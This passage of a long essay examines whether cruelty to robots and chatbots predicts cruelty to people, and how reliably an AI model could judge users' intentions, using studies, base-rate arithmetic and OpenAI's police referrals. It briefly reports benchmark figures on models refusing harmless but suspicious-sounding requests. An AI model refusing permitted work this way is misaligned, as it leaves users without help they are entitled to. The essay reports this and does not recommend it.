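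The critics are right to reject the more dramatic claims, such as that people who torture animals will go on to murder, but they haven't shown that cruelty to animals is useless for predicting cruelty to people. Studies that compare better-matched groups still find a link, and the evidence is stronger for repeated, deliberate cruelty than for a single act.

### What would carry over to machines

The link depends partly on the abuser knowing that the victim can suffer. Gullone defines animal abuse as deliberately harming an animal while understanding that it wants to avoid the harm. A man who kicks a delivery robot because he finds it funny to watch it fall over does not meet that definition.

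His kick might still be informative as vandalism. In the Finnish survey, property offences correlated at 0.53 with violent offending, more than twice the figure for hurting an animal. The comparison is a little unfair, because the survey counted several kinds of property offence but asked only one yes-or-no question about hurting an animal. Still, it suggests that damaging other people's robots could be a sign of violence for reasons unrelated to cruelty to machines. In that case, an assistant should be no warier of a man who kicks robots than of one who damages bus shelters.

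The link also depends on cruelty to animals being fairly rare, since an act that most kind people have committed can't be a strong sign of cruelty. Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen cite surveys in which 7% of French adolescents, 12% of Swiss ones and 13% of Scottish ones had deliberately hurt an animal. Kicking delivery robots for fun is probably rare as well. Insulting a chatbot may be far more common than hurting an animal, but surveys disagree.

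The user who swears therefore resembles an animal abuser in neither respect, because he believes he is shouting at software and a great many other people do the same. The person who kicks a robot may resemble an animal abuser only in doing something unusual. Someone who torments an AI agent because he believes it suffers comes closest, but research on animal cruelty can't settle whether he is also more likely to hurt people.

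## Do people who mistreat machines also mistreat people?

The obvious way to find out is to observe how the same people treat both machines and other people, but researchers have rarely done this. They have asked children why they hit a robot and paid people to play games against computers, usually without checking how those participants treat other people.

### Forty Twitter users

The study that comes closest to answering this question is small and old. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) examined people who had tweeted to two humanlike robots, Bina48 and Sophia. A coder who didn't know the study's purpose marked 1,648 of these tweets as abusive or not. The researchers picked 20 senders who had abused a robot and 20 who hadn't. They then collected 50 other tweets by each person, 25 from before the tweet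 to the robot and 25 from after it, and marked all 2,000 in the same way.

The people who had abused a robot were abusive in 15% of their other tweets, compared with 3% for those who had not.

Psychologists often describe such a gap with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Here the difference is 12 percentage points and the spread is about 11, so *d* is 1.07, which is large for psychology. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve and we picked one person at random from each group, the person who had abused a robot would be the more abusive of the two about 78% of the time.

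The scores didn't follow a bell curve, though. Nobody can be abusive in fewer than 0% of their tweets, and the spread among the robot abusers was as large as the average, which usually means that a few people were very abusive and many were hardly abusive at all. The sample was also small. A rough 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from 0.4 to 1.7, which would put the true figure anywhere between 61 and 89 pairs in 100. Strait and colleagues justified their sample size using the difference they had just found, a method that makes almost any striking result look well supported.

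Strait and colleagues, unlike most researchers on animal cruelty, started with the mistreatment and then looked at the rest of those people's behaviour, as an assistant would have to.

Their measure of that behaviour was loose. They counted a tweet as abusive if it contained anything dehumanising, from threats and racial stereotypes to calling the robot stupid. They didn't record whether it was aimed at a person, so a crude joke about nobody in particular could count. They also don't mention removing other tweets to the robots, so some of a user's "general" abuse may have been aimed at robots too. And they only looked at behaviour on Twitter, where some people are abusive to everyone even though they are pleasant at home.

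Strait and colleagues offer two explanations for their findings. People who abuse robots may have a lasting antisocial personality, or they may have been in a bad mood that affected everything they wrote at the time. The study can't distinguish between these because it covered only tweets sent around the same time as the one to the robot. For someone who tweets all day, 50 tweets might cover a single bad evening. Tweets from a year earlier would have been a much better test.

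Which explanation is right determines whether an assistant with a memory would benefit from saving a note about an insult. If personality explains the abuse, an insult in March is still informative in August. But if mood explains it, the note would be out of date within a day or two and would only mislead the assistant.

### Hesitating with a mallet

Nobody seems to have done a similar study of people who kick or hit robots. The closest is an experiment that compared how readily people hit a robot with how compassionate they said they were. All the students in Bartneck and Hu's hammer experiment complied, so researchers might learn more from how long people hesitate than from whether they obey.

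Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, and then hit it with a mallet. The robot moved around for some people and lay still for others. Some first read a story about it, and in one version it was called Frank, was friendly but easily distracted, and liked the colour red. The researchers timed how long each person took to strike, and recorded a refusal as a time slightly longer than the longest delay. Participants then filled in a questionnaire that measured, among other things, empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others.

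The half with more empathic concern waited 6.39 seconds on average, and the other half waited 3.55. These averages exaggerate the difference. The researchers' ranking of the delays implies that if people from the two halves were paired at random, the one from the half with more empathic concern would have waited longer in about 65 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 by chance.

When the robot lay still, more compassionate people tended to hesitate longer before hitting it if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37). Without a story, the correlation was close to zero (−0.12). So kind people seem to hold back when they have some reason to see the robot as a character, and otherwise hit it about as readily as anyone else. If that holds outside the laboratory, kicking a delivery robot is stronger evidence of a lack of compassion in someone who thinks of it as a creature than in someone who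 thinks of it as a machine.

Nobody checked how these participants treated people. They reported their own compassion on a questionnaire just after hitting the robot or refusing to. Darling and colleagues assumed that the order made no difference, but hitting the robot might change how someone describes himself afterwards. In BBC Science Focus, one of the researchers calls the experiment "a small step" towards finding out whether mistreating machines leads to bad behaviour elsewhere.

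People can also hesitate for reasons unrelated to kindness. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, told people to hit a humanoid robot, stopped them once they had stood up to do it, and asked what they had been thinking. Some had worried about what the robot cost, and some couldn't believe they were really supposed to use the mallet.

A robot's reactions may distinguish cruel people from others better than a story does. Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University, let participants choose between doing a boring task and giving a robot a hard shake. According to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, most were happy to shake a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they did the boring task instead. So only shaking the crying robot is unusual enough to be a strong sign of cruelty. But Wieringa was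 studying guilt and pity, and her experiments don't show whether the people who shook it anyway treated other people any worse.

### Children in a shopping mall

Some of the best observations of people mistreating robots unprompted come from Japan, and most of those people were small children. In a 2015 study, Dražen Brščić and colleagues let a humanoid robot wander around a shopping mall. Children blocked its path, insulted it, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Strait and colleagues cite this work for an estimate that 8% of people physically abuse robots, but a figure from one mall is weak evidence about adults elsewhere.

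Children were more likely to attack the robot when they were in a group and no parent was near, so the researchers programmed it to predict abuse and move toward the nearest tall person. The abuse depended heavily on the situation, and a child who punches a robot when he is with friends may leave it alone when his mother is there.

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues followed this up in 2016 by interviewing 23 children, aged five to nine, who had just abused the robot. Most said they had been curious about how it would react or enjoyed abusing it, and most thought of it as humanlike. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

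Many of these children thought the robot was somebody, or something like somebody, and kept mistreating it. This counts against the view that people mistreat robots only because they know nobody is there. But the children were very young, and children of that age also hit their brothers and sisters, usually without growing up to be violent. The researchers didn't ask how the children behaved at school, or compare them with children who had left the robot alone.

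In 2018 Merel Keijsers and Christoph Bartneck had adults talk to a virtual robot and counted their aggressive replies. The less of a mind people thought the robot had, the more aggressive they were. How humanlike the researchers had made the robot didn't predict aggression by itself. Keijsers and Bartneck compare this to human bullying, in which bullies often see their victims as lacking a full mind.

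The comparison is a bit unfair to the participants, because someone who thinks a virtual robot has no feelings is probably right, unlike a bully who thinks the same of a classmate. The finding could mean that callous people dehumanise robots as they dehumanise people, or that people are ruder when they think there is no one to offend. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to measure how much of a mind the same participants attributed to, say, a homeless stranger.

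### Tempers and targets

Some traits predict who insults a chatbot, but they aren't necessarily cruel ones. *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* describes two online experiments. When 175 people used a chatbot that worked properly, the researchers saw no increase in aggression. When another 201 used one that kept making mistakes, many became frustrated and some became abusive. Impulsive people were more likely than others to turn aggressive when frustrated.

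A man who swears at his AI assistant over a broken spreadsheet may well have a short temper, and he may snap at his colleagues too. But having a short temper is different from enjoying someone's distress, and it is hardly a reason to doubt his intentions when he later asks about something else.

Frustration is a much weaker explanation when people are abusive from the first message. According to the New Statesman (2021), a team led by the computer scientist Verena Rieser found that some people directed severe gender-based abuse at their bot's female persona, either from the start or suddenly in the middle of an ordinary conversation. The team distinguished this from abuse by people who were annoyed that a bot didn't work.

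The amount of abuse robots attract also varies with the race they resemble. Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018) analysed 535 comments on videos of three robots that looked like women, and found that commenters dehumanised the ones resembling Black and Asian women more than the one resembling a white woman. As with Sparrow's example of the man with two robot butlers, the difference is hard to explain except by the commenters' attitudes to the people the robots resembled.

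An assistant could probably learn more from the content of an insult than from the fact that someone insulted it. "Useless piece of junk" is a complaint about software, but sexual threats at a chatbot with a woman's name use ideas about women that the user presumably already had. Neither research team followed individual users to see how they treated women or Black people, so this is an inference, though I think most people would find it plausible.

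### Sadism and questionnaires

If people torment machines because they enjoy cruelty, sadism should predict who does it. Psychologists call the pleasure that some otherwise ordinary people take in others' suffering everyday sadism. In 2013, Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus let participants choose among unpleasant tasks, including killing bugs in a grinder. The grinder secretly spared the bugs. People who scored high on sadism were more likely to choose to kill bugs. In a separate experiment, only sadists were willing to do extra work for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise.

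The same trait therefore predicted cruelty to both bugs and people. But the participants believed that the bugs were dying, so the experiment is better evidence about people who torment an AI agent because they think it suffers than about people who are sure it doesn't.

Newer research on chatbots is scarce. *Exploring the Dark Tetrad in Human–GenAI Relationships* (2025) deals directly with abuse of AI companions and the "dark tetrad" of narcissism, manipulativeness, psychopathy and sadism. However, its journal has since issued an expression of concern about the ethical approval the article reports, and the publisher is investigating. Judging users on the basis of this paper would be unwise until the investigation is resolved.

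Another weakness of questionnaires is that people who admit one bad thing about themselves may be more willing to admit another. A survey that asked people whether they were callous and whether they insulted chatbots could find a link for that reason alone. The same tendency may explain the results of a study of general online behavior, described in PsyPost's *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced*. Participants who reported darker traits also tended to report posting more uncivil comments, but their traits didn't predict how toxic their writing actually was.

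### Leading teams of people and machines

Research on leadership gives much better evidence that people behave consistently towards machines and humans. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people led teams through puzzles such as working out why a machine had broken down. Each leader had three followers, who held clues that the others lacked, so the leader had to ask questions to get the clues. Everyone led six human teams and did six puzzles with AI agents as followers.

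People who led the agents well also tended to lead humans well. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for the noise in a short test. Part of this was because some leaders were clever or good at puzzles, but after controlling for these skills, the corrected correlation was still 0.69. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and said "we" more often.

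This comparison is far larger and more careful than the one on Twitter, but it measured skill, not kindness. A leader who wants to solve the puzzle has the same reason to listen to an agent as to a person, but someone who enjoys humiliating others has good reasons to hide it from people that don't apply to software.

The two tests differed most in the role of emotion. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human teams, but not with AI teams. An assistant might therefore learn from a user's instructions whether he is a capable manager, but learn little about whether his staff like him.

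### Cheating a machine that trusts you

Economic games come closer to testing decency, because players can gain by exploiting someone who has trusted them. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) used a trust game in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. The first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player can then give them 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The points were worth real money.

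In the United States, 75% of second players shared with a human who had trusted them, but only 34% shared with an AI. They hadn't expected the AI to be any less cooperative, and those who exploited it rated their guilt at an average of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. In Japan, 66% shared with a human and 56% with an AI, a gap that could be due to chance. Those who exploited the AI there rated their guilt at an average of 2.5.

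Each person played only once, against a human or an AI, so nobody can say which individuals would have cheated both. But the percentages set limits. Assume that the Americans who met a human were similar to those who met an AI. Then:

- 66% would exploit the AI, and only 25% would exploit a human.
- At least 41% (66 minus 25) would therefore exploit the AI but treat a human fairly.
- So at least 41 of every 66 people who exploit the AI, or 62%, would be fair to a human.

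The same figures limit how high the likelihood ratio can be. Suppose everyone who would cheat a human would also cheat an AI. Of every 100 people, 75 are fair to humans, and at least 41 of those 75 (55%) would still cheat the AI. The ratio therefore can't be higher than 100 divided by 55, or about 1.8. In Japan the limit would be between 6 and 7, because fewer people who are fair to humans exploit machines. An assistant would be wrong to interpret the same act the same way in both countries, although these limits are only approximate because they come from groups of at most 100 people.

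People's traits still make some difference to how they treat machines. In an online trust game with 539 participants, Upadhyaya and Galizzi also found that people returned less to bots than to humans. But participants who scored higher on honesty and humility, and to a lesser extent on agreeableness, returned more to both. In *Kindly Confused?* (2021), Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues similarly found that "social" variables predict how much people cooperate with computers. Most people treat machines less well than they treat humans, but more decent people still seem to treat machines somewhat better than others do.

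Choosing to deal with a machine because it can't disapprove of cheating may reveal more about someone's character than cheating a machine they happen to be dealing with. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018) reports two experiments with 866 people, who cheated more for money when they dealt with a machine than with a person. Giving the machine human features made no difference. In the second experiment, dishonest people who had an opportunity to cheat preferred to deal with the machine.

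The results of such games depend on details that have little to do with character, such as who gets the machine's winnings and how the machine behaves. If the winnings go to nobody, taking them hurts nobody, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* describes an experiment in which who received the winnings greatly affected how people treated their machine partners. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperated with AI agents that acted fairly about as often as with humans, but less often with agents that always cooperated. Some of what looks like contempt for machines may therefore be a willingness to exploit partners who always cooperate.

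### Does rudeness spread?

If Kant's worry about corruption applied to machines, then among people who started out equally polite, those who mistreated machines would come to treat other people worse. Parents had a milder version of this worry when voice assistants arrived. Amazon and Google responded with optional features that encourage children to say "please" and "thank you", according to BBC Science Focus.

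The limited evidence doesn't suggest a strong effect in adults. In 2019 Nathan Burton and James Gaskin surveyed 274 college students and found no sign that the way they treated digital assistants affected how they treated people. This is mild evidence against any correlation, though the students were describing their own manners, which few people do accurately.

Children may pick up habits more easily. In 2021 Alexis Hiniker and colleagues had an on-screen character teach 22 children to say "bungo" when they wanted it to talk faster. Most of the children then tried the word on a parent who was speaking slowly, but far fewer tried it on a researcher they had just met, so they were selective about where they used the habit. Cruelty might spread more or less easily than a harmless joke like this one.

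### How far the evidence goes

The research supports a link between unprovoked verbal abuse of robots and abusive language elsewhere, but the size of the link is very uncertain, and the main evidence comes from 40 people on one website in 2018. The research also gives some support to the idea that compassionate people are slower to hurt a robot they see as a character. Nobody has properly studied whether people who kick robots are more violent.

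The user who swears is most likely impatient. The person who kicks the robot is harder to judge, because the best observations of people like him are of children under ten. An assistant has the most reason to be wary of the person who sets out to torment a machine without provocation and wants to see it in distress. Even then, the evidence comes mainly from a small study of tweets and from experiments with bugs.

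A better study wouldn't be very difficult to run. Researchers could ask several hundred adults to share their past conversations with chatbots, separate the abuse that followed an error from the abuse that didn't, and ask colleagues and relatives how the participants treat people. They would have to repeat the comparison a year later to check whether any bad temper was lasting or temporary. Volunteers would probably be better behaved than average, since people who abuse chatbots may not want to share the transcripts.

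## How often would an assistant's judgement be right?

Even if researchers ran such a study and found a strong link, an assistant would have to apply it to one user at a time, usually from text alone. If a man mentions that he kicks delivery robots for fun, the assistant has to work out whether he really does it, guess why, infer what sort of person he is, and then predict how he will treat people. It can go wrong at any step, and a mistake at one makes the later ones less reliable.

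### Did he really do it?

His remark could be a true report, an empty boast, a joke, a line from a story or a test of how the assistant reacts. The closest well-studied problem is spotting lies in written statements. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 3,653 computer models built for this purpose. When half the statements were lies, the average model classified 74.4% of them correctly, and large language models did no better than older methods. People, including professionals, often do no better than chance.

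If a model is equally good at recognising lies and truths, 74.4% accuracy means it is about 2.9 times as likely to label a lie as a lie as it is to mislabel a truth as one (74.4 divided by 25.6). That likelihood ratio is some help, but less than the accuracy figure suggests when most statements are true. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, the models averaged 83.6% accuracy. If that majority was true, someone who believed every statement would have done better, scoring 90%.

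Language models may be too ready to believe what they're told. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that models given a simple instruction leaned towards judging statements truthful, and that larger models were not notably more accurate. The models it tested are old by now, but a stronger model may not do much better with a single sentence about kicking robots, because the sentence might contain no clue to whether it's true.

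Jokes and stories aren't lies. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) analysed more than 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved fiction, including roleplay. A small number of heavy users produced much of it, so the share of users who write fiction is probably lower. Most requests for a story are easy to recognise, but roleplay is harder because a user may stay in character for an hour without mentioning that he is playing.

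People signal jokes differently in different places. *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that Nigerians can signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English into Pidgin, a cue that the usual tests of sarcasm detection don't cover. An assistant that knew only American sarcasm might take a sarcastic boast in Pidgin literally.

An assistant has an advantage over a search engine because people explain themselves in conversation. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) quotes Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, who found it easier in some ways to judge a threat from a chat than from a search for how to make a bomb. He still saw false alarms from people writing fiction or indulging in fantasy, and from researchers inventing believable threats to test the chatbot.

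These false alarms weaken the evidence even if kicking robots is a sign of cruelty. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 in 1,000 cruel users truthfully mention kicking robots, compared with 1 in 1,000 other users, so the statement is four times as common among cruel users. If another 1 in 1,000 of each group says the same thing as a joke or in a story, and the assistant can't tell the difference, the rates become 5 and 2 in 1,000, and the statement is only 2.5 times as common among cruel users.

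### Why did he do it?

People with opposite motives can use the same words. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs questions with both an innocent and a malicious backstory. Someone who asks how to make fire without matches may be preparing for a camping trip or may want to burn evidence of a crime. No reader can tell which from the question alone.

When a motive is unclear, current models seem to assume less malice than people do. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares how models and people judge whistleblowers in stories, such as a doctor who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for services never provided. Google's Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models all rated the doctor as less eager to harm his colleague than human readers did.

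The difference was larger when the researchers asked for motives in free text. In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, get back at or embarrass the colleagues, depending on what the employee did. At most 1% of Gemma's answers did. Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93% when the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge.

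Wu and Shi also examined Gemma's internal activity to see whether the model detected malice without reflecting it in its ratings. They found no sign of this. The signals for self-interest and intent to harm were weak both in the model's internal activity and in its ratings.

This suggests that an assistant would rarely infer cruelty if a user only mentioned kicking robots, but might readily do so if he added that he hated them. However, models may judge kicking robots less charitably than reporting fraud, because only reporting fraud is admirable. We also can't say whether the models or the people were right, because the characters were invented and had no real motives.

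Tests of when models refuse requests also indirectly measure how they judge intent. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), current models consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and trickier set of harmless requests. On sets of harmful requests, they refused 59.7% to 98.4%.

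Models are therefore fairly good at recognising harmful requests but much less reliable when a harmless request looks suspicious. However, these tests only measure how well models judge requests, not the people making them. To learn how well models judge people's intentions, researchers would need to know what real users went on to do, which they can seldom find out.

### What is he like?

Language models are quite good at guessing facts about people from their writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had models guess details such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

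Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, ran a similar test on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which people described themselves and asked a model to infer the missing details from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Its mistakes followed stereotypes, so they affected some groups more than others.

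Personality is harder to judge. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), Peters, Cerf and Matz had 566 Americans chat with a bot built on GPT-4 and then fill in a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. When the bot steered the conversation to draw out the user's personality, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with the questionnaire results. When it only acted as a helpful assistant, the correlation was 0.12. If the bot used these estimates to sort people into the higher and lower halves for a trait, it would be right about 65% of the time in the first case and 54% in the second, compared with 50% by chance.

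More recent results are mixed:

- Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. No correlation with a trait reached 0.30. A model run repeatedly on the same interviews gave almost the same scores, so its mistakes could easily pass for reliable judgements.
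- Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, got correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 by having a model ask 20 questions designed to reveal personality. Only 33 people took part.
- Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained small models on 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. The models had to choose among three levels of each trait, and beat random guessing in several cases but not all. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, the best accuracy was 61%, and longer histories gave better results.

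Agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to kindness, and the studies differ on how well models detect it. Desmarais reports that it was among the easiest traits for the models trained on ChatGPT histories to detect. Matšenas and colleagues found the weakest correlation for agreeableness, and the models that Zhu and colleagues tested rated far too many people as highly agreeable.

None of these researchers measured cruelty or trustworthiness. They also checked the models against people's own descriptions of themselves, which is a problem if the aim is to identify manipulative people who describe themselves as kind.

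Some of the models the researchers tested were modest even at the time, and today's best might do better. The bigger obstacle is probably a lack of information. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, then had a model use the interviews to answer surveys as each person would. The model's answers matched theirs 85% as well as their own did when they retook the surveys two weeks later. An assistant may know nearly as much about someone after months of conversation, but not after only fixing a spreadsheet.

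An assistant that judges someone's traits correctly may still be wrong about what he will do. If text is linked to behaviour only through the trait, we can multiply the correlation between text and trait by Mischel's figure of about 0.3 for traits and behaviour. That gives 0.12 × 0.3, or about 0.04, for the helpful assistant, and 0.44 × 0.3, or about 0.13, for the bot that probed people's personalities. Even the probing bot would be right only about 54% of the time about whether a user will be in the half that behaves worse.

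The multiplication is a simplification. It covers single acts rather than long-run habits, and it leaves out cases where text is direct evidence of what someone will do, such as when they state their plans.

### One user in a thousand

Even if the assistant made no mistakes in the earlier steps and always knew exactly how each user treated machines, it would still face the problem that serious danger is rare. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

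Suppose that 1,000 of an assistant's million users intend serious harm to somebody, and that two thirds of them insult chatbots, compared with one third of everyone else, in line with Searchable's survey figure. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so an insult raises the chance that a user intends harm from 0.1% to 0.2%. An assistant that flagged everyone who insulted it would flag about 667 people correctly and 333,000 wrongly.

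Sustained cruelty should be a better sign. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users intend serious harm, and that sustained cruelty appears in 10% of them and 1% of everyone else. The assistant would then flag 100 people rightly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 1% of the people it flagged would intend harm. It would also miss the other 900 who do.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time, again for a million users.

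| Change to the example of sustained cruelty | Flagged rightly | Flagged wrongly | Chance that a flagged user intends harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 9,990 | 1% |
| Only 1 user in 10,000 intends harm | 10 | 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 1 user in 100 intends harm | 1,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
| Half of those who intend harm show the cruelty | 500 | 9,990 | 5% |
| Only 1 in 1,000 of the other users shows it | 100 | 999 | 9% |
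| Only 1 in 10,000 of the other users shows it | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If 1 user in 1,000 intends harm, the flag will be right half the time only if the sign is about 1,000 times as common among dangerous users as among everyone else. Even the ratio of about 27 from the flawed comparison of animal cruelty among arrested men would raise the chance that a flagged user intends harm to only 2.6%.

The best way to reach a ratio of 1,000 is to find a sign that harmless people almost never show. Finding a sign that is more common among dangerous people helps less. Even if every dangerous person in the example were cruel to chatbots, the chance that a cruel user was dangerous would be only 9%.

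Suppose a third of an assistant's users write fiction with it, and it mistakes the fiction of 3 in every 100 of these writers for real cruelty. It would then wrongly flag 1% of all its users, however rare real cruelty was. To wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 users, it could misread the fiction of only 3 in every 10,000 writers.

The same sign would be much more informative about a common trait. Suppose 1 user in 10 regularly bullied people, and sustained cruelty appeared in 10% of the bullies and 1% of the others. Among a million users, the assistant would flag 10,000 people rightly and 9,000 wrongly, so 53% of its flags would be right. Cruelty to chatbots could therefore be a decent guide to who is unpleasant, even though it is a very poor guide to who is dangerous. Someone choosing a flatmate might care whether a person is unpleasant, but an assistant rarely needs to know that about a user.

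### When a user states a plan

An assistant doesn't need to judge a person's character if he tells it that he is going to hurt somebody. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and he was soon writing about killing his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), he wrote that he would do it before the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. A deputy who read the chats saw them as rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

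The police could check what they read by visiting the woman, who had saved many of his harassing and threatening messages. They then arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and the court gave him eight years' probation.

Even this evidence was not entirely reliable. He had told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). The threat mattered even if he was exaggerating about the guns, because he had named a real woman and was already harassing her.

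We can apply the same illustrative arithmetic to stated plans. Suppose that 5% of users who intend serious harm describe a specific plan, and that 1 in 100,000 other users writes something that looks the same. Among a million users, the assistant would flag 50 people rightly and about 10 wrongly, so about 83% of its flags would be right.

But if novelists, fantasists and testers raised the figure for harmless users to 1 in 1,000, the assistant would flag 999 of them, and the chance that a flagged user was dangerous would fall to about 5%. A stated plan is strong evidence only if somebody can distinguish it from fiction. Names, dates and places all help, as do a user returning to the same target for weeks and a potential victim whom the police can ask.

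Reviewers can also underestimate the danger in alarming chats. OpenAI's tools flagged conversations about gun violence by an 18-year-old who later allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company banned the account in June 2025. Its staff debated whether to tell the police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), but the company did not alert them before the attack. The decision looks terrible in hindsight, though many people who describe gun violence to a chatbot presumably never hurt anyone.

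OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI made more than 200 of these referrals to the police between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for judging that number. We don't know how many of the referrals were justified, or how many dangerous users the company missed.

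In the example of sustained cruelty, the assistant would flag about a million people for every 100 million users, too many for human reviewers to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

### Bad intentions and good manners

If assistants became warier of people who mistreat machines, and people found out, mistreatment would become a weaker sign of bad character. A man who wants help with a fraud can easily stop insulting his assistant, while many harmless users would go on swearing because they don't follow the news about assistants or are too annoyed to care.

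In the example of sustained cruelty, suppose half of the dangerous users who show the sign learn to hide it, and nobody else changes. The sign now appears in 5% of dangerous users and 1% of the others, and the chance that a flagged user intends harm falls from 1% to 0.5%. If nine in ten hide it, the ratio falls to 1 and the sign is useless. If more than nine in ten hide it, sustained cruelty becomes slight evidence that a user is harmless.

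Many people with bad intentions have good reasons to sound pleasant. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning accounts whose owners had posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging. None of this requires being rude to ChatGPT, and romance scammers are presumably practised at being charming.

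People give up more by hiding a plan from an assistant than by hiding bad manners, because they lose its help with the plan. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed three classmates at a Finnish school in May 2025 had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. He couldn't have got that help without revealing a good deal of what he was working on. He could have said it was for a novel, so direct evidence can be faked too, but someone planning an attack on a real school would have to keep up that cover story through many follow-up questions.

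The sign wouldn't disappear immediately. Impulsive people don't plan their manners, and someone who torments chatbots for pleasure would have to give up that pleasure to hide it. The Florida man kept describing his plans to ChatGPT even though OpenAI had said publicly that it might report users to the police. But the people who learned to hide the sign would mostly be careful ones, and careful people who mean harm are the most important for an assistant to notice.

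### When weak signs add up

An assistant could combine cruelty to machines with other evidence, just as doctors often diagnose an illness from several symptoms that would each mean little alone. OpenAI already combines signs other than cruelty to machines. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information a user could misuse when their recent chats show warning signs of possible violence.

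The arithmetic can be powerful. If the signs are independent, we multiply the starting odds by each likelihood ratio in turn:

final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3.

Three signs with a ratio of 10 each would turn 1 chance in 1,000 into an even chance.

Independence here means that having one sign doesn't make another more likely, either among dangerous users or among harmless ones. This often fails because one innocent cause produces several signs. A thriller writer might ask about sedating a guard dog, draft a threat to an ex-girlfriend and have a character torment an AI agent, all for the same book. Once the assistant has seen one of these signs, it learns little more from the others about whether she is dangerous, so multiplying the three ratios would overstate the evidence against her.

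A man might boast to an assistant about kicking delivery robots and ask how much sedative a large dog can safely take. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask this question mean to harm a dog, and that such boasts are five times as common among them as among the others. The boast then raises the chance that he means harm from 0.1% to about 0.5%, which hardly justifies treating him differently.

Now suppose he adds that the dog belongs to his neighbour and barks all night, and that such a remark is 50 times as common among people who mean harm. Without the boast, the chance that he means harm would be about 5%. With the boast, it is about 20% if the two signs are independent. The boast now makes a difference that a sensible person might act on, though the remark about the neighbour is stronger evidence.

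So a weak sign can count if it is a real sign, if it doesn't share an innocent cause with the others, and if the other evidence has left the assistant in serious doubt. Even then, the assistant can ask whether the neighbour knows about the sedative, and the answer will probably be more informative than how the person treated the robots.

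## What would such judgements cost users?

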